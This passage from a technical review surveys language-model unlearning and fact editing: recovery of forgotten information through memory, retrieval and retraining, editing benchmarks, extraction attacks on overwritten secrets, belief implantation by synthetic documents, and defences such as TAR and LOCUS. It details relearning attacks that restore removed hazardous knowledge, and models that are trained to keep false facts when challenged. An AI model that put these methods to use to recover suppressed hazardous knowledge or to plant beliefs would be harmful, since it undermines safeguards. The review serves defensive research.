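which keeps only half of the change that unlearning made. The same would happen, apart from the other model's own changes, in a merge with any relative that still had the knowledge. Half of the change could be enough to keep an answer suppressed, or it could be too little, and there seems to be no direct experiment that settles this for unlearned language models. A merge with a model that never unlearned could also bring back knowledge that the first model had truly lost, so recovery after such a merge wouldn't prove that the unlearning was shallow.

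### Prompts, retrieval and stored memory

A model can also get forgotten information from the text it reads. Many systems search documents and add the results to the prompt, and *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools, often keep notes from earlier conversations. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues, without an experiment, that removal can't stop a model from using information in its prompt or working it out again. A retrained control could also use an answer in its prompt, so this kind of recovery doesn't show whether the weights still hold the information. It still matters to anyone who has asked a company to delete their data.

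*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned TOFU into a test for agents. The researchers used three methods to make Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B unlearn ten authors, producing six unlearned models. They then gave the models a memory of stored notes, a search tool, or both, and scored each answer by its word overlap with the reference answer. Adding memory raised scores on the forgotten authors in five of the six models. The largest rise, from 16.8% to 30.1%, was in a Qwen model that had looked like the most successful case of unlearning before memory was added.

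Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore access to forgotten answers, but their description of the experiment leaves this in doubt. According to a figure caption, the stored notes contain nothing about the forgotten authors, yet elsewhere the paper describes a document collection that covers all 200 authors. The scores fit the caption better. Across the six models, memory raised the average score by about 22 points on retained authors but only 4 on forgotten ones. If the notes had covered both groups, the increases should have been more similar. Notes about other authors might have helped the models recall the forgotten ones, as in the retraining experiments. Or they might just have shown the models how a typical answer is worded, which would also raise a score based on shared words. Giving the same notes to a retrained control would help distinguish these explanations. The benchmark's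 design includes a retrained reference model, but the published results don't include one.

The search tool instead lowered the average score from 29.7% to 12.9% on forgotten authors and from 34.9% to 17.3% on retained ones, so the agents had become worse at answering in general. One of the Qwen models, unlearned with gradient difference, returned nothing for more than half of the questions. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a working search tool would bring forgotten facts back.

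A model's weights and memory can also contaminate each other, which *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls backflow. For instance, a model whose weights still contain a patient's diagnosis might write it into its notes. After the developers cleaned the weights, the notes would put the diagnosis back into the prompt. If the developers later trained the model on its own conversations, the diagnosis could return to the weights. The paper proposes cleaning the weights and memory together and tracing which stored items depend on the deleted ones. On medical questions this worked better than the methods it was compared with, though the tracing may miss information that passes between several agents.

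A system may still work out a secret after the note that states it is deleted. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 invented secrets in long conversation records, and covers only stored text, not the model's weights. Zhang (2026), in the news article *删了聊天记录，AI就真能忘掉你的秘密吗？*, explains that each secret is stated openly in the record and can also be pieced together from about eight harmless remarks, such as travel bookings or appointments. The benchmark measures how often a system still works out the secret using its own search, and how often the same model can do so when shown every relevant note that survived. Without any notes, guessing never counted as a recovery, because the model had to choose correctly twice with the options in a different order.

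Deleting only the open statement of each secret left 85% to 99% of the secrets recoverable from the remaining notes. The researchers then had a language model choose ten more remarks to delete from twenty that the system's search had found. This left 39% to 76% recoverable, although deleting about three well-chosen remarks would have been enough for the average secret. In one type of system, which stores each remark separately, ordinary questions then revealed only 7.5% to 10.7% of the secrets, but 41% to 46% could still be recovered from the notes. The main obstacle was that the search often missed the remaining clues, so the system neither used them in its answers nor listed them as candidates for deletion.

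## Whether edited facts hold and spread

Unlearning only has to remove an answer, but a model edit has to replace it with a new one that the model uses wherever it is relevant. For example, the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami in 2023, so a model with older training data names the wrong employer. After an edit to this one fact, the model should name Inter Miami however a user words the question, including in free-form answers, without adding nonsense. It should also infer that Messi now plays in an American league, and still know who his mother is.

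The best-known tests of such consequences date from 2023 and used models that are now old and small, so their exact numbers are out of date. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found much the same weaknesses, and one showed that earlier work had also scored the edits themselves too generously.

### Rewording and free answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 general-knowledge questions and edited only facts that a model had got wrong. For example, they edited a model with the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the answer "Horacio Coppola", then asked "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". They tried six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

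Rewording the question lowered accuracy only moderately. After edits with ROME, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 69% of the original questions and 57% of the reworded ones. Averaged over all methods and models, the figures were 39% and 35%. The drop was much larger on CounterFact, an older benchmark of deliberately false edits, where ROME fell from 88% to 49% on the same model. Some of that drop may come from distraction, because CounterFact's paraphrases begin with unrelated text, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

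The low scores on the original wording are more surprising, because earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. Yang and colleagues traced most of the gap to the scoring. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and asks only for the next token, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions. It also cuts the response off at the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for each matching token. The table shows how the same edits to Llama 3 8B scored on a sample of 3,000 questions as the researchers made the test more realistic. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in added modules.

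| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A judge model marks the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0% |

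Letting the model decide when to stop lowered scores the most for nearly every method that still worked. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued writing. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Another correctly dated April Fools' Day to April 1st, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A judge marks such responses as wrong, although the edit did change the answer. The bottom row is therefore a fair measure of how useful the edited model is, but it understates how often the model gave the new fact. Scores also depend on the set-up, since ROME's 69% on the full set of about 10,000 questions is well above the 55.6% here.

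These questions need only short answers. Locate-and-edit methods have also done badly on the harder test of writing longer texts that rely on the new fact, such as a recipe or a program.

### Facts that follow from the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, gave the name *ripple effects* to the other changes that an edit should bring with it. Messi's new club changes his league and his country of residence. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. Suppose an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother:

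- The brother should now have Prince as a sibling.
- The model should be able to give the profession of Prince's sibling.
- It should name the brother as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- The edit should also apply to Prince Roger Nelson, his full name.
- Tyka Nelson, his sister, should remain his sister.
- His mother should remain his mother.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the six tests. They scored at least 87% everywhere when the question used the subject's full name. They did worse on questions about an edit's logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular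 ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more related facts that need to change.

When the edited models failed, they usually didn't give the old fact. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA 7B, the model gave the original answer in 20.5% of cases. In 45% it said something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. The share of original answers is low partly because the benchmark includes questions whose answers the edit doesn't change, and on those the original answer counts as correct.

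Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on questions that take two to four steps. In one, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The right answer used to be Emeryville, the home of Pixar, and is now Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. The model gets three wordings of each question and passes if it answers any of them correctly. These are the results for GPT-J:

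| Method | Recalls an edited fact | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the multi-step question | Answers it after reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original facts) | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-J could recall every separate fact for 84.6% of the questions after ROME edits but could answer only 7.4% of them. That should be compared with the 40.5% it could answer before editing. ROME therefore kept a fifth of the original ability, or half when the model wrote out its reasoning. Even 40.5% may be too high a standard. The original model might have been trained on text that places WALL-E's makers in Emeryville, but no text links the film to Beijing,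 the answer after the edit, so the edited model has to do all the reasoning itself.

The gain from written reasoning matters because many current models reason in writing before they answer. Once such a model has written "Inter Miami", it can work out the league from its own text. However, research on multi-step questions still relies on GPT-J. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests edits in different layers of that model, using 240 questions in which the edited fact is the first step and 359 in which it is the second. For each question, it checks separately whether the model knows the edited fact when it is reworded, still knows the unedited fact, and can combine the two.

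The order of the steps could matter because a network computes layer by layer. If a question mentions only "the founder of Paisley Park Records", the model has to identify Prince before it reaches the edited layer, or the edit may have no effect. But in Cohen and colleagues' older results, ROME on GPT-2 scored almost the same whether the edited fact came first (37.9%) or second (37.7%), so order can't have been the main problem there.

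The same models did much better when they read the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question and changed no weights. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore draw many of the inferences, but weight edits did not give them the new fact in a form they could reason with. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which keeps the edits in a separate store and has the model split a question into steps, draft an answer to each step and check the draft against the stored edits. MeLLo also outperformed the weight-editing methods by a wide margin.

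### Facts that should stay the same

Editing a model's answer about which club Messi plays for shouldn't change its answer about when London's clock tower was completed. Single edits usually don't cause such changes, and Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects on unrelated questions.

Other facts about the same person are at much greater risk. After ROME edits, LLaMA correctly answered only 20.6% of the questions about popular subjects that it had answered correctly before and whose answers should not have changed. With the new fact in the prompt instead, it answered 78.0% correctly. For random subjects, the figures were 38.9% with ROME and 69.6% with the prompt.

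ROME's formula suggests why an edit can damage other facts about the same subject. The key $k_*$ represents only the subject, so any question that names Messi can retrieve the new value $v_*$, whether it asks about his club or his mother. This is harmless if $v_*$ differs from the old value only in what it implies about the club. But ROME chooses $v_*$ mainly to make the model say "Inter Miami", and many vectors will do that while damaging other information about Messi.

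A test limited to facts about other people would miss this damage, so anyone who edits a fact about a person should also check a sample of other facts about that person.

### Where a model keeps a fact

Locate-and-edit methods assume that it is best to change a fact where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, using causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore technique behind ROME. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer with the intact name, $p_{\text{noise}}$ its probability with the scrambled name, and $p_\ell$ its probability after restoring the activations around layer $\ell$. The tracing effect at that layer is

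$$T_\ell=\frac{p_\ell-p_{\text{noise}}}{p-p_{\text{noise}}}$$

A value of 1 means that restoring those activations brings the answer back completely. The researchers then used ROME at one layer at a time to insert a false answer. If $q$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $q^*$ its probability afterwards, the rewrite score is

$$S=\frac{q^*-q}{1-q}$$

which is 1 if the model becomes certain of the false answer. If the assumption were right, edits would work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At ROME's usual layer, however, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Knowing which layer ROME had edited explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

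ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from edits there, and the 94.7% doesn't mean that one layer is ideal. The experiment mainly shows that ROME can override a fact at almost any layer, including those where causal tracing finds little sign of it. This is probably because each layer adds to a running vector that later layers use, so a strong enough addition at an earlier layer can outweigh the model's original answer. Hase and colleagues also designed a version of the editing task that closely matched causal tracing. In that version, the tracing effect predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

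So a successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was, or that it has gone. Another reason for doubt is that ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward blocks, while Suslik and colleagues found that models also keep knowledge in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. When they removed topic-related features from these vectors alone, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% on multiple-choice questions about the erased topics, compared with 77% when they added random noise to the same vectors instead.

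Work on individual neurons shows how widely a fact is spread across a model. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off until a model got a fact wrong. According to 新智元, this took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. When they intervened on the neurons that helped the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The model evidently still held much of its information about the author, which led it to a similar name. A test that counts every wrong answer as forgetting would miss this remaining information.

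Neurons also serve more than one fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that pushes the output towards "John" both for questions about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove knowledge of hacking would also weaken an answer about the Bible. However, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, and that the neurons behind a fact mostly represent related concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state. A fact spread over a hundred neurons may therefore still be readable, even though it is difficult to edit precisely.

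### Whether the old fact is still there

Whether the old information remains in the weights after an edit matters a great deal if the edit was meant to overwrite a private address, but hardly matters for Messi's transfer, since his old club is public knowledge.

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) uses a strict standard, under which a deletion is incomplete if the right answer appears in an attacker's list of $B$ candidates. Twenty candidates are few enough to try one by one, for instance as passwords. With $B=20$, attackers who could inspect the model's internals recovered 38% of the facts that ROME and similar methods had overwritten, and attackers who could only ask the model questions recovered 29%. These rates are less serious for a fact like someone's native language, which twenty guesses would often include without any help from the model, than for a telephone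 number.

A defence designed for attacks on the model's internals reduced the 38% to 2.4% without further damage to its other knowledge, and it gave some protection against attacks it wasn't designed for. Training on varied wordings of the question did not stop attackers who only asked questions. The paper suggests that defences may always lag behind new attacks.

### Many edits and later training

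The experiments so far mostly restored the original model after one edit or a few related ones. A company that corrects errors as users report them would edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 corrections in a row. Afterward, the edited models answered an average of 9.3% of the corrected questions correctly. FT-M reached 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model.

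FT-M was relatively successful, but it disrupted the models' answers to unrelated questions. The researchers scored how well the models preserved those answers, where 100% means no disturbance. FT-M scored 7% on Llama 2, 20% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama 3. GRACE scored 100% on unrelated questions but only about 2% on the corrected ones.

Edits fail more often as they accumulate. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but then declined sharply, and later batches worked less well from the start. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in a single batch, but no method reached 30% on 1,000 edits in the tests that varied batch size. A company could therefore collect its corrections and apply them to the original model all at once, though most would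 still fail.

This is also indirect evidence about later fine-tuning, since FT-M is a kind of fine-tuning and each new correction trained the model further. It doesn't show how many edits would survive a customer's fine-tuning on other material, which changes the weights in different ways. If an edit only overrides the old fact, further training could bring that fact back, as it often does after unlearning, so anyone who fine-tunes an edited model should test the edits again.

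### Training on synthetic documents

Another way to put a new fact into the weights is to train the model on many invented documents that take the fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this training with AlphaEdit, a more recent locate-and-edit method, and with stating the fact in the prompt. The comparison used 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in most editing studies.

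For each fact, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it is true, with background and consequences. A language model then turned the description into documents such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revised them. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

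One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used it, Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven or a recipe web page. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Models trained on the documents and models given the fact in the prompt both applied it in all these settings. Models edited with AlphaEdit did badly, and often expressed only one aspect or consequence of the fact.

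The researchers then told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Models with the fact in the prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to convince the other model. In a separate test, Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, also kept the implanted facts when it thought for longer. Linear probes showed that training on the documents usually made the model represent the new fact much as it represents true ones.

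This works better for plausible events than for claims that contradict basic knowledge. It worked for a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour, which is similar to the example of Messi's new club. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Real corrections should be easier in this respect, because true facts fit the rest of what the model knows.

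The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit only accepts single-sentence edits, so the researchers split each detailed description into separate claims and inserted them all. Correcting a single fact, such as a person's employer, would be easier. The judge also skipped responses that didn't clearly favour either version of the fact, which could hide some confusion. But RippleEdits and MQuAKE also found that older methods failed to carry edited facts into related tasks, so the unequal set-up is unlikely to fully explain AlphaEdit's failure to do so.

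A model that keeps giving the new fact when challenged may still contain the old one. These tests show only which version the model uses, and someone with access to the weights could still look for the other.

### Which corrections editing can carry

Weight edits suit a small number of isolated facts that people ask about directly. The date of a minor historical event is a good example, because little follows from it and a short answer is enough. Even then, editing makes sense mainly when the correction has to be in the weights, as in a small offline model with no room for extra text in its prompt. Whoever makes the edit should test it by letting the model answer in its own words, then check other facts about the same subject.

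Messi's employer is a poor candidate for editing because it has many consequences and will change again. For such facts, it is better to put the current answer in the prompt or let the model look it up. The model can then reason with the new fact, and the next update replaces a line of text without further damaging the weights. A search can miss the right document, and a user can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its prompt. For an ordinary true correction, these problems are likely to matter less than an edit that breaks other facts about the person.

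Synthetic documents are worth the effort when a fact is important, has to be in the weights, and should affect the model's actions as well as its answers. Few corrections will justify generating 40,000 documents each. A long list of changes is better made in the next version's training data, because a thousand successive edits left most of the tested models either without the corrections or badly damaged. Replacing a secret with a new answer only suppresses it, and someone allowed twenty guesses may still recover the original.

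## Making removal harder to reverse after training

None of the standard unlearning losses accounts for later training. Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods that do. Some simulate an attacker's training during unlearning, some move the weights further from their original values, and some choose more carefully which internal directions to change. The approach that takes the most compute discards some or all of the old weights and trains a new model to copy the unlearned one.

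*Tamper resistance* is how much further training a model withstands before the removed knowledge returns. High resistance can mean that the knowledge is gone, or that something in the model obstructs training on the topic, even on facts the model never knew. A retrained control has no such obstacle and would learn the material at normal speed. An obstacle may be enough for a company that wants to keep hazardous knowledge from attackers, but only until somebody finds a way around it.

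### Training against simulated recovery

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assume an attacker who has the weights and can afford several hundred steps of fine-tuning, but not a large share of the cost of training a model from scratch. TAR starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning, then repeats three steps 750 times:

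1. Copy the weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This changes its weights by some amount $a$.
2. Calculate a loss on the copy, $L_{\text{TR}}(\theta+a)$, which is low if the attack failed.
3. Find the change that would lower this loss and apply it to the original weights, while also training on harmless text to preserve other abilities.

With $L_R$ as the loss on harmless text and $\lambda$ as the relative weight of the two goals, the objective is

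$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\theta+a)\big]+L_R(\theta)$$

Computing an exact gradient would require tracking how each change to $\theta$ alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this computation by treating $a$ as fixed.

Tamirisa and colleagues chose an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over possible next tokens. Training with this loss eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step. With the more obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

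They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 24 to 26 attacks per subject, each 500 steps long by default. On the biosecurity questions in WMDP, accuracy was 70.5% originally, 28.1% after TAR and 35.2% on average after the attacks. The same attacks raised RMU's accuracy from 31.2% to 64.9%. However, TAR considerably reduced general ability. Accuracy on the other MMLU subjects fell by an average of 10.6 points, and in the biosecurity experiment it fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

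Average resistance across attacks overstates how secure a defence is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance varied when the attacker trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and under some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They showed that they could fix such a weakness once they knew about it, but an attacker can choose a method after the defence is finished. Shone and Dunlap found greatly amplified neurons after TAR, which also suggests that TAR blocks access to knowledge more than it removes it.

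Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) prepares for any small change to the weights instead of simulating a particular attack. It is an older training technique that Fan and colleagues adapted to unlearning in 2025. If $L$ is the unlearning loss, SAM looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization shifts the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that would undo the unlearning fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights as they were before the shift. Training therefore ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights do little to undo the unlearning. A long attack can still move the weights out of that region.

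Three other groups have since tried SAM, with disappointing results. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that its protection weakened considerably as they extended relearning to 500 steps. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, saw inconsistent gains that often came with a loss of general performance. Suslik and colleagues saw no improvement, though they note that SAM was designed for methods that update all of a model's weights, and theirs did not.

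Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, prepare for an attacker who has only part of the forgotten material. They suppose that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses the whole forget set. Training on any part of the set would then disable the inhibitor and bring everything back. To create several inhibitors, they divide the forget set into parts and run an existing unlearning method in stages:

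| Stage | Material to unlearn | Material to retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and ordinary data |
| 2 | A and B | C and ordinary data |
| 3 | A, B and C | Ordinary data |

In stage 1 the model has to suppress A while still answering questions about B and C, so it needs an inhibitor that affects only A. If an attacker later retrains the model on B, the inhibitors that cover B stop working and C comes back too, but the A-only inhibitor remains.

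A simple classifier behaved as this account predicts. Retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning gave no protection in the other direction, since retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 96%. Layered RMU showed the same one-way protection on the language model Zephyr-7B. A developer should therefore put the material that attackers are least likely to have in part A. Layered SimNPO gave weaker but more even protection in the two directions.

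Qian and colleagues also found an attack that removes some, but not all, of their method's protection. Most of their tests retrained the model on multiple-choice questions. Retraining on running text instead raised recovered accuracy by an average of 5% for ordinary RMU. For layered RMU, it raised recovered accuracy by 10% when the attacker had later parts and the test covered earlier ones, which is the case the layers are meant to protect against.

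### Moving further from the original weights

Further training might easily restore knowledge because unlearning leaves the weights so close to where they started. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this on image classifiers that had to forget particular training images. After unlearning, accuracy on those images was about 50%, the same as for a retrained control. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on the retain set alone, which included none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% after many different unlearning methods but stayed at 50% for the control, so the unlearned networks must have kept information about those images.

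Two measurements predicted how well a network would resist. One is the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The other, linear mode connectivity, concerns the networks that lie between them:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

If the loss rises between $t=0$ and $t=1$, a ridge separates the two networks. Otherwise they lie in the same valley, and further training can easily undo the removal.

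Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design methods that also control where the weights end up, and report better resistance than any earlier method. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ from the unlearning loss, so that training favours weights further from $\theta_0$. But distance can't be the only goal, because damaging the model also moves the weights. The evidence comes from networks that had memorised the labels of individual images. Language models store facts that many documents repeat and that many other facts depend on, so distance may predict resistance less well in them.

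### Choosing which directions to change

There is evidence that whether unlearning lasts in language models depends more on what it changes than on how much damage it does. Sondej and Yang noticed in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) that forgetting usually survived an attack if it happened before the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but was usually reversible if it happened later.

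Their explanation is that unlearning one fact damages general concepts that other facts share. Training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France can weaken its concept of a capital. By their measure, which compares the weight updates for two facts, unlearning the Paris fact disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupted the Paris fact itself. When an attacker trains the model on text about other capitals, the shared concept recovers, and so does the fact about Paris.

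CIR tries to leave the shared concepts alone. In an ordinary update, each token changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors, the activation $h$ that enters the matrix and the gradient $g$ that arrives from later layers:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,h^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. CIR finds the average activation over the forget set and the directions along which activations vary most, and removes these from $h$. It does the same for $g$. What remains is mostly specific to the fact, so the update changes little else.

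Xiao and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why some changes are reversed first. They applied principal component analysis to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, while changes along minor directions lasted much better.

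The reason is that activations on almost any related text vary strongly along the dominant directions, so an attacker's training sends large gradients along them. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant, the analysis gives

$$\text{fraction of the change reversed}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula assumes that the network is approximately linear and that the attacker's data has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

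Xiao and colleagues built minor component unlearning (MCU) on this analysis. It removes the average and the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The loss then depends only on the minor directions, so training mainly changes those. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The relearning test is Deeb and Roger's, so the last column gives accuracy on facts left out of the retraining. "MLP breaking" is a loss from Sondej and Yang that disrupts the outputs of the feed-forward blocks on hazardous text.

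| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU has little effect by itself. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and adding MCU to CIR lowers the final score by a further 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two columns, which falls from 17.0 points to 5.7 with this addition. But half of that reduction comes from a higher score *before* relearning, which is no advantage.

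A further experiment supports their explanation. Accuracy after relearning was 36.9% when they removed the same number of middle-ranking directions instead of the dominant ones, and 37.6% when they removed random ones. Both figures are about the same as with CIR alone, so the benefit comes from removing the dominant directions in particular.

LOCUS, the method of Das and Roy, restricts both the directions and the places where a model changes. It has three stages:

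- **Where:** The researchers pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They swap the activations of one component at a time between the two and measure how much the score of the right answer changes. This identifies the components that matter most, and LOCUS edits about 1% of the weights within them.
- **What:** The differences in activations between paired questions define a small set of directions associated with the hazardous knowledge. LOCUS removes from these whatever overlaps with the directions that ordinary text uses. If the columns of $Q$ are the remaining directions, each selected weight matrix $W$ becomes $W(I-\lambda QQ^{\top})$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.
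- **How:** A hundred steps of further training suppress what is left. Before each step, LOCUS removes the part of the update that would most affect performance on ordinary text.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS reduced average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on five general benchmarks. Gradient ascent lowered WMDP accuracy almost as far but kept only 87.4% of general performance, so the main benefit of LOCUS is that it does less damage to the model's other abilities.

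LOCUS also slows recovery without preventing it. Das and Roy fine-tuned the unlearned models on 100 biology questions from WMDP. With LOCUS, biology accuracy rose from 37.8% to 51.2% after 50 steps and 58.4% after 100, compared with 64.8% for the original model. The gradient ascent model reached 52.4% after only ten steps, so recovery to a similar level took roughly five times as many steps with LOCUS. Das and Roy describe this result as resistance, not deletion. Before this retraining, linear probes on the edited layers had scored about 31.5%, close to guessing. The later recovery shows that this low score did not mean the knowledge was gone.

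The other methods in this group leave the token embeddings alone. EMBER, from Suslik and colleagues, edits them. To erase a topic such as Harry Potter, it takes 300 sentences about the topic and 300 from Wikipedia at large, and collects the embeddings of all the tokens in them. It then approximates this collection as a product of two matrices:

$$E^{\top}\approx ZY$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a direction that a small group of tokens shares, and $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it token $t$ contains. For instance, the tokens for "Hogwarts" and "wand" might share a direction. EMBER picks the directions that belong mainly to tokens from the topic's sentences, has a language model check the choice, and subtracts them:

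$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F} Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $F$ is the set of chosen directions and $\delta$ is the strength. The edit changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic, and most of the harm to the model's writing involves words from that topic.

EMBER works best together with a similar edit to the feed-forward blocks. With both edits, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the erased topics was 29.1%, and fine-tuning on paragraphs about those topics raised it to 35%. With earlier methods, accuracy returned to between 70% and 76% under the same test. The paragraphs might have taught something new even to a model with no knowledge of the topic, so the small increase could partly reflect difficulty learning from them. If the model no longer represents what "Hogwarts" means, it may learn less from text that uses the word.

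### Copying behaviour into a new model

The methods so far all start from weights that learned the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues asked whether anyone could repair such weights by training on outputs alone. They pretrained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and made Korean the forget set. A retrained control saw only the English. They then trained two students to copy the control's word probabilities on both languages, by minimising

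$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{control}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

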